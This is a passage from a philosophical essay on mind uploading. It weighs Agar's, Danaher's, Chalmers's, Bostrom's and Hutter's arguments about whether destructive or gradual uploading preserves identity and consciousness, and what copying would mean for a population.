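Levy answered that the value of a prize depends on what you already have. As Danaher explains, a multimillionaire might prefer a 1 per cent chance of £150 million to a certain £1 million. By the time uploading exists, the people choosing may already have the modest enhancements and be bored with them. Agar had considered a similar reply and thought that we cannot adopt the standpoint of people so much more capable than we are. We can't, but those people will be the ones choosing. Agar's argument gives a contented person a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that an ambitious person would be irrational to accept. Chalmers, who wanted to be a peer of superintelligent machines, would presumably put U well above L.

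Agar also defended his estimate of the risk. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), a post on Danaher's blog, describes Agar's later reply to Levy. In it he appealed to epistemic modesty, the idea that if people with the same evidence and no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagined an all-knowing being who offers you a bet on your philosophical views, in which you win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar was fairly sure that physicalism is true but would not stake his life on it. Danaher objected that this merely restates the wager, which is correct, though the example also illustrates that people argue for views they would not bet on.

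Modesty is a stronger reason for caution about identity than about consciousness. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, respondents who leaned towards seeing uploading as death outnumbered those who leaned towards seeing it as survival by two to one. Someone who deferred to that result would put the chance of surviving destructive uploading well below 48 per cent.

### When the alternative is death

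For someone about to die, L is close to zero, so almost any chance of survival makes uploading worthwhile. Agar accepted this point, which he credited to Walker, but thought few people would be in that position. He expected that before anyone learned to upload a mind, medicine would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Uploading would then mean risking a very long future.

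Danaher pointed out that Agar's forecast, even if correct, would not matter to a patient whose illness is still incurable when uploading arrives. He suggested that Agar might instead want such a patient to take a treatment that would extend their life by a few months, in the hope that a cure comes in time. Whether that is good advice depends on how near the cure is.

A dying patient might also have their brain preserved, in the hope that doctors will one day revive it and replace it gradually. On the illustrative figures, an immediate scan offers a 48 per cent chance of survival, while gradual uploading offers 72 per cent if the brain is revived. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of revival is greater than two in three. Nobody has revived a whole human brain after cryopreservation, so a patient with these credences should probably choose the scan, even though Chalmers hesitated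 over that method.

### From one person to a population

If a billion people upload and each has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious afterwards, there could be an 80 per cent chance that all the uploads are conscious and a 20 per cent chance that none are. This would be so if the same technology produced them all and the doubt is about whether that technology can support consciousness at all. Surgical accidents, by contrast, affect only some patients. If the surgery kills one patient in a hundred, about ten million of the billion will die and the rest will live. A mistake about consciousness could leave no survivors to notice it.

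Nick Bostrom described such an outcome in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels but with no conscious beings to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Faulty uploading could lead to such a society, but Bostrom also worried about competition among conscious uploads. It could push them to keep handing over mental tasks to more efficient specialised programs, until the systems that remained worked very well but were no longer conscious.

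Chalmers's arguments do little to rule this out. He expected people to enhance themselves after uploading, and thought it reasonable to believe that the original person survives if their mind is overhauled one component at a time, as long as there is enough psychological continuity at every stage. That claim concerns identity, and his argument that consciousness lasts through gradual replacement requires each new part to do exactly what the old one did, while enhancements are meant to do something different. In the 2022 interview with Epoché Magazine, he allowed that once technology transforms whole brains, there could eventually be beings that are intelligent but not conscious.

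Agar suggested that speed alone might remove consciousness. The mental processes that let us catch a ball or keep our balance are fast and unconscious, so perhaps no process above a certain speed can be conscious. This is weak evidence, because those processes differ from conscious thought in many ways besides speed. If a computer ran every part of a mind a million times faster, the relative lengths of its thoughts would stay the same.

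Even if uploads are conscious, copying could change how people treat them. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter predicted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), his contribution to the symposium, that life would lose value once it became cheap to duplicate. He thought that we value life partly because a person is expensive to raise and replace. He expected governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him could do the same research almost for free. People might take up deadly sports if the worst result was restarting from yesterday's backup. He also thought it might become ethically acceptable to freeze, alter or kill digital minds at will.

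Hutter made this prediction even though he was confident that both slow and fast uploading preserve identity and consciousness. His prediction is plausible as a forecast of how people would behave, and Chalmers called his discussion of the social consequences "well-taken". But a life that is easy to create may still matter just as much to the person living it. Parents who could easily have another child would not be wrong to grieve for the one they lost.

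The deadly sports also depend on a disputed theory of identity. If survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness, a climber who falls to their death does not survive, and someone else wakes up with the climber's memories of the day before. By the illustrative credences, a climber with a biological brain would have only a 48 per cent chance of surviving as the backup. People would not discover the mistake from experience, because every backup would wake up convinced that the method had worked. If the method failed, people in a society that used backups routinely might die every day without anyone regarding it as death.

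One precaution against an empty world would be for some people to stay biological, or for everyone to make a copy and keep the original. Agar considered the second idea and warned that uploads and biological people might not live together peacefully for long. Uploads could keep gaining power at an increasing rate, while biological people would improve slowly or not at all. The precaution might therefore fail for political reasons.

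### What Chalmers has said since

Chalmers returned to uploading in *Reality+* (2022), a book about virtual worlds. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022), he accepted that we can never know for certain whether an upload is conscious and that uploading might only create a zombie, but he still drew the same conclusion from neuron replacement.

An interviewer for Epoché Magazine asked Chalmers whether the book recommends uploading piece by piece because consciousness requires it or only for safety. "I guess it's a safety thing," Chalmers replied. He thought that even if someone were destroyed and duplicated all at once, the duplicate would probably be conscious. The harder question, he thought, was whether the duplicate would be the same person.

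SelfAwarePatterns describes a case that may be closer to how gradual uploading would really happen. A patient with a damaged visual cortex receives an implant that does the same general job. Years later another implant replaces a damaged amygdala, and the replacements continue until no original brain tissue is left. The blogger, a functionalist, would be content with this but wonders whether Chalmers would be, because the implants would not copy the fine organisation of the tissue they replaced. The patient would never be a functional isomorph of their earlier self, so Chalmers's argument that consciousness survives replacement would not apply, even if the replacement were gradual.
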